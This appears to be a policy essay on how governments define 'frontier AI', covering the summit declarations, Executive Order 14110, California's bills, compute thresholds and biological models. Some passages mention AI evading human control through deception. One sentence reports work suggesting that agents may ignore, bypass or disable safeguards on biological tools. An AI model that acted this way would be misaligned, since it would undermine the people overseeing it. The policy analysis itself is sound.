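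In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, February 2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that Americans have long used the idea of open terrain, as in land grabs and gold rushes, to excuse imperialism and exploitation, and that the same could happen with AI. Frontoni and Epasto also trace the frontier metaphor to colonial expansion in *AI as the “final frontier”?* (2026).

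Older uses of the phrase support part of this. As an adjective, "frontier" has meant pioneering or innovative since at least 1955, the date of the Oxford English Dictionary's first example, about guided missiles. Making Science Public found "frontier AI" in *China Daily* in March 2018, where a minister promised to tackle science issues at the frontier of AI, with no suggestion of catastrophe. So Stilgoe was wrong that OpenAI had coined the term. The association with severe danger came later, mainly in 2023, and the word now suggests both innovation and danger.

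The connotations' effect on policy is hard to measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, argues that even apparently neutral terms direct policymakers towards some features of a technology and away from others. One study it cites found that policymakers tend to prefer definitions of AI based on human-like performance, and its researchers suggested that this might turn their attention to future threats. An effect is therefore plausible, but the government's documents show that it selected harms through explicit conditions on scope, which would have had the same result under a plainer name.

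### Evidence of influence and guesses about motive

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed the severity of existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Two months later, company employees co-wrote the paper whose definition the government borrowed. The idea of an international summit did not start with the companies, however, since a House of Lords committee had suggested one in 2018.

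The companies' motives can only be inferred. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the American cigarette makers who met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. The theory fits the fact that talk of distant dangers can crowd out rules on present products. It explains less well why LeCun, who worked for one of the largest developers, played the dangers down, or why many people outside the industry share the worry. Sincere fear and commercial interest would have led to much the same meeting in May 2023, so the meeting is not evidence for one over the other.

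### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The later summits moved away from the Bletchley agenda in stages. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept the word "frontier", most prominently in the companies' safety commitments. Ministers also used it in their joint statement, where they named help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight as severe risks that frontier models might pose. But they placed these within a full spectrum of AI risks, including those from current models, and the leaders' declaration listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

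The meeting held in Paris in February 2025 was renamed the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement is about inclusive and sustainable AI and does not use the word "frontier". The signatories' priorities included wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, the future of work and the technology's environmental effects. Several of these subjects had been in the 2023 open letter. The signatories praised the two earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the meeting turned to boosterism when it should have continued Bletchley's work on frontier safety and security.

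The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Within days it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias, keeping to the narrower agenda that the summit series had moved away from.

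Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The others included economic development, science and access to computing resources. The broader agenda did not necessarily satisfy critics of the narrow one. In the opinion piece *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam complains that the series has become a showcase for companies selling AI and has sidelined academics. The open letter had wanted more attention to people whom AI was harming, and a summit that showcases companies does not meet that request any better than one about bioweapons.

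### The scientific report's choice of "general-purpose AI"

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific assessment, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. The chair announced it as a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw it. The interim version, which the UK government (2024) published that May, used "advanced AI" in its title and focused on general-purpose AI.

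This term also covers models that do not match the best of their day, such as a free chatbot two years behind the leaders, and so brings in harms that come from millions of people using ordinary models. The report grouped the risks as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It put bias and loss of control, which the summit's organisers had separated in 2023, together under malfunctions, and placed jobs, market concentration, privacy and the environment under systemic risks. A 2023 forum post, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, had recommended using the terms in much the same way. It described "frontier AI" as very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but said that AI governance should not be limited to them.

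Changing the term from "frontier AI" to "general-purpose AI" would still leave out most of the open letter's examples. Software that scores borrowers, predicts crime or recognises faces is usually narrow, so neither term covers it, however much harm it does.

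## General-purpose models or any model with dangerous abilities

The countries at Bletchley defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, but also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The first criterion is the range of things a model can do, and the second is the harm it could cause. Anyone who accepts the second has to explain why a model's range should matter.

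### The narrow-AI clause at Bletchley

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* considers narrow AI as well as general AI because officials did not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be". They also thought general AI might use narrow AI as a tool. For example, a chatbot that is poor at predicting protein shapes could run a program that is good at it.

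In its annex on future risks, the UK government argued that risk depends on a model's capabilities and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks at which it can match human performance". This was an argument against building the paper around artificial general intelligence, but it applies equally to the annex's requirement that a frontier model perform a wide variety of tasks.

The clause is hard to apply. In the declaration, which the UK government published, the comparison with "today's most advanced models" comes after the words about narrow AI, and it is unclear whether the comparison covers narrow AI. If it does, someone has to choose what to compare a narrow model with. Comparing it with general models on its own task would exclude almost no narrow models, since a chess program, for example, beats the best chatbot at chess. Comparing it with programs of the same kind would include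 only the best in each field.

If the comparison does not apply to narrow models, any "relevant" narrow model that could cause harm counts. Credit-scoring software can cause harm too, so excluding it depends on the word "relevant", which the signatories did not define. The introduction suggests that they had few systems in mind, because it describes narrow AI as a source of the harm the summit addressed only "in a small number of cases".

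This had little practical effect because the declaration imposed no duties. Six months later, the companies at Seoul made promises that covered only general-purpose models and systems, without the declaration's exception.

### The "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the summit opened. Its main term was "dual-use foundation model", where "dual-use" refers to technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The text in the Federal Register (2023) sets five conditions, and a model had to meet all of them:

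- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns from raw data, for instance by predicting missing parts, without people labelling the examples.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, another name for weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It shows high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

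The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. It introduced them with "such as", so other serious risks could count as well. A model with these abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as refusing every question about weapons.

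The first four conditions describe a large general-purpose model, and the fifth describes a dangerous one. A model had to meet all five, so the definition excluded powerful models with no dangerous abilities and dangerous models that worked only on genomes.

Arc Institute's Evo shows how this worked for biology. Evo is a model of DNA trained on more than 300 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, from bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms. The institute calls it a "foundation model for biology" because it can handle DNA, RNA and proteins. It has seven billion parameters, so it failed the size condition regardless of its abilities. Its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion and would have met that condition, but its training data, a collection of genomes, would have counted as broad only on a generous reading.

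The fifth condition was also difficult to test. *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can determine whether a model performs well at risky tasks as certainly as they can count operations. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for the models that developers had to report, and it set interim conditions.

### The lower threshold for biological data

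The interim conditions covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. Neither threshold required a model to be general, so a protein model could fall under the reporting duty without meeting the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model.

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Until official guidance on such tests existed, the results had to include any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, find software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Most of these tests would not apply to a model that only reads and writes protein sequences.

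The duty to report models also fell on "companies", whereas the duty to report large computing clusters fell on companies, individuals and other organisations. A university with a large protein model might therefore have argued that it did not have to report it. That would have been a large gap, because universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

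The word "primarily" left another gap, which Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified in early 2024. A general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about 10 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers split text or sequences. Public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. At 300 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, these would come to 2.1 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the training data. A developer could have trained such a model on all of these sequences without having to report it, because its data would not be primarily biological and its compute would be below 10^26.

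Galactica-120B, a language model trained mainly on text but partly on protein and gene databases, took more than 10^23 operations to train. Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it because biological data made up less than half of its training data.

The Commerce Department proposed a standing rule in September 2024, which the law firm Akin Gump summarised in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The interim conditions ended when President Trump rescinded the whole order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

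### California's three-part test

California's SB 53 has no lower threshold for biology, so a biology model counts as a frontier model only if it passes the same 10^26 line as any other model and is also a foundation model. According to the statute's text on the legal research site Counsel Stack, a foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

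The first test is about what went into the model, the second about what its developer intended, and the third about what other people could do with it. None of them concerns danger or sets a minimum size. A general-purpose model with harmless abilities is covered if it took enough compute, whereas the federal definition did not cover such a model.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether a large genome model meets the three tests. It is certainly adaptable, since other researchers can fine-tune it to predict the effects of mutations, find a gene's function or design new sequences, but it is less clear whether those are "distinctive" tasks or variations on one task. Its training data are broad for biology but narrow compared with a web crawl, and its output is always a sequence or a score for one. The question has no practical effect yet, because the largest biology training runs that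 Epoch AI found used about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. If the legislature lowers the threshold that far, the three tests will decide whether biology models are covered.

Although SB 53 counts expert-level help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, it does not require developers of protein-design tools to assess that risk. If someone made a weapon with both a frontier model and a protein-design tool, the harm would count as a catastrophic risk only if the frontier model had materially contributed to it.

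### A protein model under each text

Two models show how much depends on the wording of a definition. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. xTrimoPGLM-100B is a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of protein data much as a chatbot is trained on text. Users can fine-tune it for many purposes, and it can propose new proteins. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it in 2023 with about 6 × 10^23 operations. The American order would have had little practical effect on either model, so the table concerns only the wording.

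| Text | AlphaFold 2 | xTrimoPGLM-100B |
|---|---|---|
| UK definition, 2023 | Out, not general-purpose | Out, not general-purpose |
| Bletchley Declaration | In only if "relevant" and potentially harmful | In only if "relevant" and potentially harmful |
| Executive Order 14110, definition | Out | Probably out, because its data and uses are narrow |
| Executive Order 14110, interim threshold | Out, too little compute | In, at six times the threshold |
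| California SB 53 | Out | Out, too little compute |

Only the interim threshold definitely covered a biology model, xTrimoPGLM-100B. It applied because of the model's size, and didn't require evidence that the model could do anything dangerous.

### What the evidence shows about biological models

Estimates of how many models exceed 10^23 operations are poor. In early 2024 Epoch AI identified one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute used to train leading protein language models had grown about 3.7 times a year since 2021, with a possible range of 2 to 6. At 3.7 times a year, a tenfold increase takes less than two years, so several models have probably passed 10^23 by now. Epoch AI's 2026 database contains 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, but it has compute estimates for only a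 small subset, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, which is too few to confirm this.

The exact compute threshold may not matter much for safety. Epoch AI concluded that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for abilities that people could misuse. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold also use about a tenth of the compute of the top protein language models. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological foundation models on specific tasks. A low compute threshold is therefore most likely to miss the tools that work best for those tasks.

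RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case, and the other 29 as neither. Several of the 13 had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system. The index rates the potential of biological tools, so it cannot establish whether a "Red" tool is as dangerous as a leading chatbot.

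BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that researchers used AI to generate 16 new viruses, several of them more infectious than their natural templates. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the work shows that AI can design a working virus but not that it can design a human pathogen. NTI found that biological foundation models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly, especially in cases unlike their training data, and the experts it consulted described the period as one of refinement more than fundamental change.

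*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. It judged the existing studies to be early, often speculative and sometimes weak in method. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagreed about the language models, arguing that they could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Language models have improved a great deal since the review, so its finding about them is out of date. Its criticism of the evidence still applies to biological tools, for which expert ratings are more common than experiments.

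The difference in precautions is much better documented. In Epoch AI's database, 95% of frontier language models have some safeguard against biological misuse, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Developers of about 2.5% of all the models documented a risk assessment before release. In an earlier, smaller dataset, fewer than 3% of models had safeguards, although Villalobos and Atanasov noted in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that the most capable ones tended to have more.

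A model's safeguards may not work. The developers of Evo 2, for example, removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences from its training data, but anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on the missing sequences to recover the lost ability.

### Why breadth might matter

The case for covering only general-purpose models, like the case for relative definitions, is that it is hard to foresee what a model can do. The developer of a tool that predicts protein shapes knows roughly how people will use it, while the developer of a general-purpose model does not. If regulators want to find unknown dangers, they should look where the range of possible dangers is widest, and deal with a known danger in a narrow tool through a rule written for that tool.

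General-purpose models also reach more people. Many biological tools require users to know biology and programming, prepare the inputs correctly and interpret technical results. A chatbot takes questions in plain language. The weapons example in Executive Order 14110 reflects this concern, since it is about helping non-experts.

But an expert with a better tool may be able to do more damage than a novice with a good tutor. SecureBio, commenting to the US government on the order, warned that AI could raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people make agents worse than any found in nature. It argued that biological design tools pose this danger as well as foundation models, and named two that design proteins, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, made a similar case to the British government about tools they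 called "narrow but highly capable". Breadth is irrelevant to this harm, because a tool that made a virus better at evading immunity would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

The two arguments can both be right because they are about different people and different harms. Requiring generality makes sense in a definition meant to find unforeseen abilities, but not in one meant to prevent engineered pandemics. The Bletchley signatories, who named biotechnology as a special concern, were trying to serve both purposes in one sentence.

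AI agents have made the separation harder to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) keeps the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose models and treats biological tools as a separate category, but it examines what happens when people combine the two. An agent can help a novice choose a tool, prepare the inputs and interpret the output. It might also rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open-source code, or restore abilities that a developer had filtered out. The Forum cites RAND's experimental work as a sign that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into the tools.

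British officials raised this possibility in 2023. It gives some support to the generality requirement, because safeguards on the general-purpose model would also limit what a novice could do with the narrow tools, though they would not limit an expert who can run the tools without help.

### The risk of covering ordinary science

A definition that covered any model with a potentially harmful ability could include a large share of the AI models used in biology. Nearly half of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database design proteins or small molecules, most of them for medicine. A program that finds molecules to block a protein in a cancer cell might also help someone look for a poison. Read literally, the Bletchley wording covers such a program unless the word "relevant" excludes it. Hundreds of university groups would then have to assess their software, and many have no lawyers or safety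 staff.

The rating of 57 tools suggests that this would be wasteful. Half of the leading tools it covered were not flagged, and the proportion is presumably higher among ordinary research software. The Forum avoids some of the problem by focusing on tools that help to design, engineer or optimise biological agents, and setting aside many that only classify data, interpret results or check quality. Executive Order 14110 required a "serious risk", which would also exclude many tools.

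Good and bad uses often depend on the same ability, so neither approach can separate them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict which variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Predicting immune escape is also one of the abilities that put tools in the "Red" group. A rule that restricted every such tool would slow the response to the next pandemic, so it makes more sense to start with an assessment, as the "Amber" rating does, than with a ban on release.

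Some safeguards do not depend on defining the model. The Forum recommends that companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening works the same way whether a sequence came from a chatbot, a protein model or a textbook. The Forum reports that upgraded screening software can detect some sequences that AI has rewritten or that a customer has split into fragments, though the software needs constant updating.

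## Training compute as a fixed line

Under a qualitative definition, someone has to judge whether a model is advanced, general or dangerous enough to count as frontier AI. A compute threshold removes most of that judgement. Under the interim rule in Executive Order 14110, the developer of a general-purpose model only had to calculate whether training would take more than 10^26 operations.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

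One estimate starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 35% utilisation:

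- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second
- Time to reach 10^26: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

With 10,000 of the same chips, the run would take about eleven months.

The other estimate needs no information about the chips, only the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

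This formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same data would take 10^25 operations, far below the American line.

The threshold is a total number of operations, but news reports have often described it as a speed. CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* both gave it as 10^26 operations per second. A computer that fast would need a hundred billion of the chips in the example, even at full utilisation.

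### Why the number appealed to lawmakers

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They point out that developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a rule based on it can apply during training. For example, it can require strong security to prevent the theft of partly trained weights.

The cost of compute also limits who has to comply. Clark (March 2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that reaching 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips would take 34.7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or $69 million at $2 an hour. He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total to $104 million. The estimate for the older A100 chip was $119 million before any such allowance.

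These prices are now out of date. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that rate held, Clark's $69 million run would cost a little under $30 million by the end of 2026. That is still too much for nearly all university groups, but a well-funded start-up could afford it.

The third attraction was that compute had tracked general ability. Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's training compute and the accuracy of its predictions. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to accuracy, from accuracy to ability and from ability to risk are all imperfect.

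They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to cheat. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular benchmark without making it much less able, but using less compute with the same methods makes the model worse. In TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023), however, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists expected a threshold to encourage companies to get the same performance from less compute. Both can be right, since simply training less doesn't benefit a developer, while better methods are very valuable with or without a threshold.

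### Where 10^26 came from

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as one option for a legal line. They also suggested exempting everything below it, so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. Less than four months later, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the same number. It is not publicly known whether the order's drafters took the number from the paper.

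The order contains no justification for the figure, but officials gave a reason when they announced it. According to CIO Dive, one official told reporters that, as they understood it, the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market". Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who attended a briefing, told TIME that officials had set the threshold to miss current models but probably catch the next generation.

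Epoch AI's estimates at the time fit this account. It estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of 10^26 operations, and that the compute behind leading models was doubling every six months. At that rate, compute grows fivefold in about 14 months, so a model at the threshold would have been due around May 2024, given GPT-4's release in March 2023. The first, Grok 3, arrived in February 2025. Officials were right that the next generation would reach the threshold, though it did so later than the trend implied.

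Officials chose 10^26 as a round number a little above the training compute of the best models of 2023, and the threshold then stayed fixed. None of this identifies it as the point where models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, at and below the frontier. They classed 10^26 as above the frontier in 2024 and the EU's 10^25 as at it.

The government also meant the number to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own conditions. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers of such models. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and said it expected to update the conditions as technology advanced (Federal Register, 2024). By the time President Trump rescinded the order, state legislators had borrowed the number.

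Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored California's SB 1047, defended the threshold on slightly different grounds. According to a September 2024 ABC News report, he wrote that developers had tested existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the threshold excluded many models known to lack them. That was a good reason to exempt the models of the day, but a weaker one to exempt later models trained with better methods and the same amount of compute.

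People who have tried to set a compute threshold for danger directly have not agreed on one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numbers. The proposed thresholds above which training would be prohibited range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### The same ability from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after a year at the slowest rate, and under 2 × 10^24 at the fastest. A tenfold fall would take about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

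The range is wide partly because researchers have to infer progress from models that differ in many ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one direct method, which takes a model that was among the best when it came out, finds at least three later models with similar scores and less training compute, and fits a trend line through them. The method can also be reversed to measure how much ability rises over time among models with the same training compute. This rise matters for a fixed compute line because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 can do more than one trained with 10^26 in 2023.

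Algorithmic progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, compared with a 32-fold gain from hardware. It attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. For very small models, the algorithmic gain over the period could have been as low as 20-fold.

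Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could lower the compute threshold using a formula tied to new models' benchmark results, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. This formula would cope with steady improvement if applied on a schedule. But if most progress comes in rare jumps, the threshold would barely change for years and then lag behind when an update was most needed, unless regulators recalculated it often.

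A compute threshold also does little to slow the research that makes it less effective. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100 chips, both of which are far below any reporting threshold.

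California is an example of the gap that has opened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 by an expert group that Governor Newsom appointed, described frontier models as the most capable foundation models and listed eight from March of that year. One was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Three months later the state enacted a definition with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which almost certainly excludes this model. By the formula above, training a model of that size on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Alibaba would have needed about 5 × 10^14 tokens, roughly thirty times as many, to reach it.

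Analysts disagree about which way the line should move in response. *The Closing Window* concludes that it must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a standard that is meant to rise, so that it keeps applying to only a few systems. The disagreement is about the line's purpose, since efficiency gains push down a line that marks a level of danger, while growth in training runs pushes up one that marks the leading group. Heim and Koessler would lower it as training becomes more efficient, but raise it if regulators learn that the models it covers are safe, or if cheaper chips put too many small developers above it. They would also consider how well society can withstand attacks and failures.

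### Compute used after the main training run

Both estimates above cover pre-training, the long run in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They wrote that later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest comparable case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model, and recalculating the total each time would be a heavy burden.

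That advice describes an earlier generation of models. Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model with 10^12 parameters on 10 million problems, and the model attempts each problem 16 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 1.6 × 10^12 tokens. Writing each token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so the total is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the pre-training run. With eight times as many problems, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pre-training.

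If that developer had stopped pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations, the smaller programme would have taken the total just past 10^26. The model's status would then have depended on whether the rule counts reinforcement learning, as California's does. Heim and Koessler's practical objection still applies to the thousands of customers who make small adjustments to a model, but not to a developer's own planned training. Some treaty proposals deal with the problem by setting a separate limit for training after the main run. One in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit training that uses more than 10^24 operations in total or more than 10^23 after the main run.

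Compute used for answering is harder to fit into a definition. A reasoning model gives better answers if it writes more intermediate steps, or makes several attempts and picks the best, and the person running it can decide how much compute to use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model trained with 10^24 operations might in this way match one trained with 10^26 that answers in a single pass. These figures illustrate how large the effect could be and are not measurements.

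A single answer uses far less compute. At 2 operations per parameter, the same invented model needs 2 × 10^18 operations to produce a million tokens of reasoning, one fifty-millionth of the threshold. That would not reach any limit of the present kind, and Ansari notes that the EU and US thresholds do not mention compute used for answering. He reviews twenty ways to monitor or control models while they are in use. Fifteen rely on technology that large commercial providers already run, but none works adequately against a determined state, and providers have no control over an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

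Heim and Koessler expected in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training would not let a model leap several generations. Some of these techniques work better on larger models, so the biggest models might keep their lead. This reasonably supports using compute to rank models of the same period, if their developers use similar methods. It does not show that a given number of operations means the same ability or danger from one year to the next.

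### When developers do not publish the figure

Many companies do not disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate inputs to the two calculations, such as how many chips a developer used and for how long, or how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it was trained on. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for four well-known models, two from their developers and two estimated by Epoch AI.

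| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Reported by developer | 30 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate | 4.8 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Reported by developer | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Outside estimate | 1.5 times |

All four are below 10^26. The result for GPT-4 is fairly safe, because the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of almost five to change it. For GPT-5 a factor of 1.5 would be enough, which is a small error when the number of chips and the length of the run are both uncertain. The exact method of measurement therefore matters for a company just below a legal line. Heim and Koessler thought it mattered little because compute was growing fourfold each year, which holds for trends over several years.

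Governments could reduce the uncertainty by asking cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and so could confirm a total without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler consider this one of the main advantages of compute. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, and none has set up an independent technical check. Regulators who accept those figures know more than the public, but they depend on the company's honesty and its way of counting.

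### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of the threshold do not claim that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations. ABC News reported that in 2024 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with that much compute. The executive order would have required the developer to report on the model but would not have stopped the training.

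Heim and Koessler think compute should decide which models get a closer look, and tests of ability should then decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They accept a crude measure if the duty attached to it is fairly cheap, such as notifying a regulator or running evaluations. They would allow some precautions, such as tighter security, from the start, as long as developers could drop them if the model proved harmless.

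Other regulators also use fixed thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant is above a set concentration, and studies the site thoroughly only if it is. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the risks they create, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful.

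Several critics accept a limited role of this kind. Ansari rejects the idea that training compute determines ability at the frontier, but keeps compute as a preliminary screen. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, was more critical, writing in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and that thresholds as then implemented would probably fail. Her objection is strongest against rules that would impose a ban or a costly safeguard based on the number alone.

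Some proposals would use training compute as more than a filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could use it to help judge whether a developer should have foreseen harm. A large training run may show that a company had the money to test its model properly, but it is weak evidence of what the tests would have found. Courts might also wrongly treat a small training run as a sign that the developer had no reason to worry.

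Even when the threshold is used only as a filter, missing a dangerous model is harder to correct than catching a harmless one. Evaluations can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, at the loss of some of the developer's time and money, but no rule requires anyone to test a dangerous model below it. Efficiency gains, distillation and longer reasoning all make it more likely that the threshold will miss a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures, such as evaluations of ability or the number of users, as compute becomes less informative. Counting users would also help address a complaint from Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, who told ABC News that the threshold doesn't account for the harm widely used products can do.

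Ability tests could give regulators a second way to cover models below the compute line. A May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little compute its developer had used. *Legal Considerations* reports that legislators narrowed the definition by replacing this clause with the $100 million cost condition, after objections that the bill would stifle innovation.

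## The definitions in US state laws and federal bills

California's SB 1047 covered newly trained models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers had to calculate the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training, so owning chips instead of renting them did not lower the reported cost.

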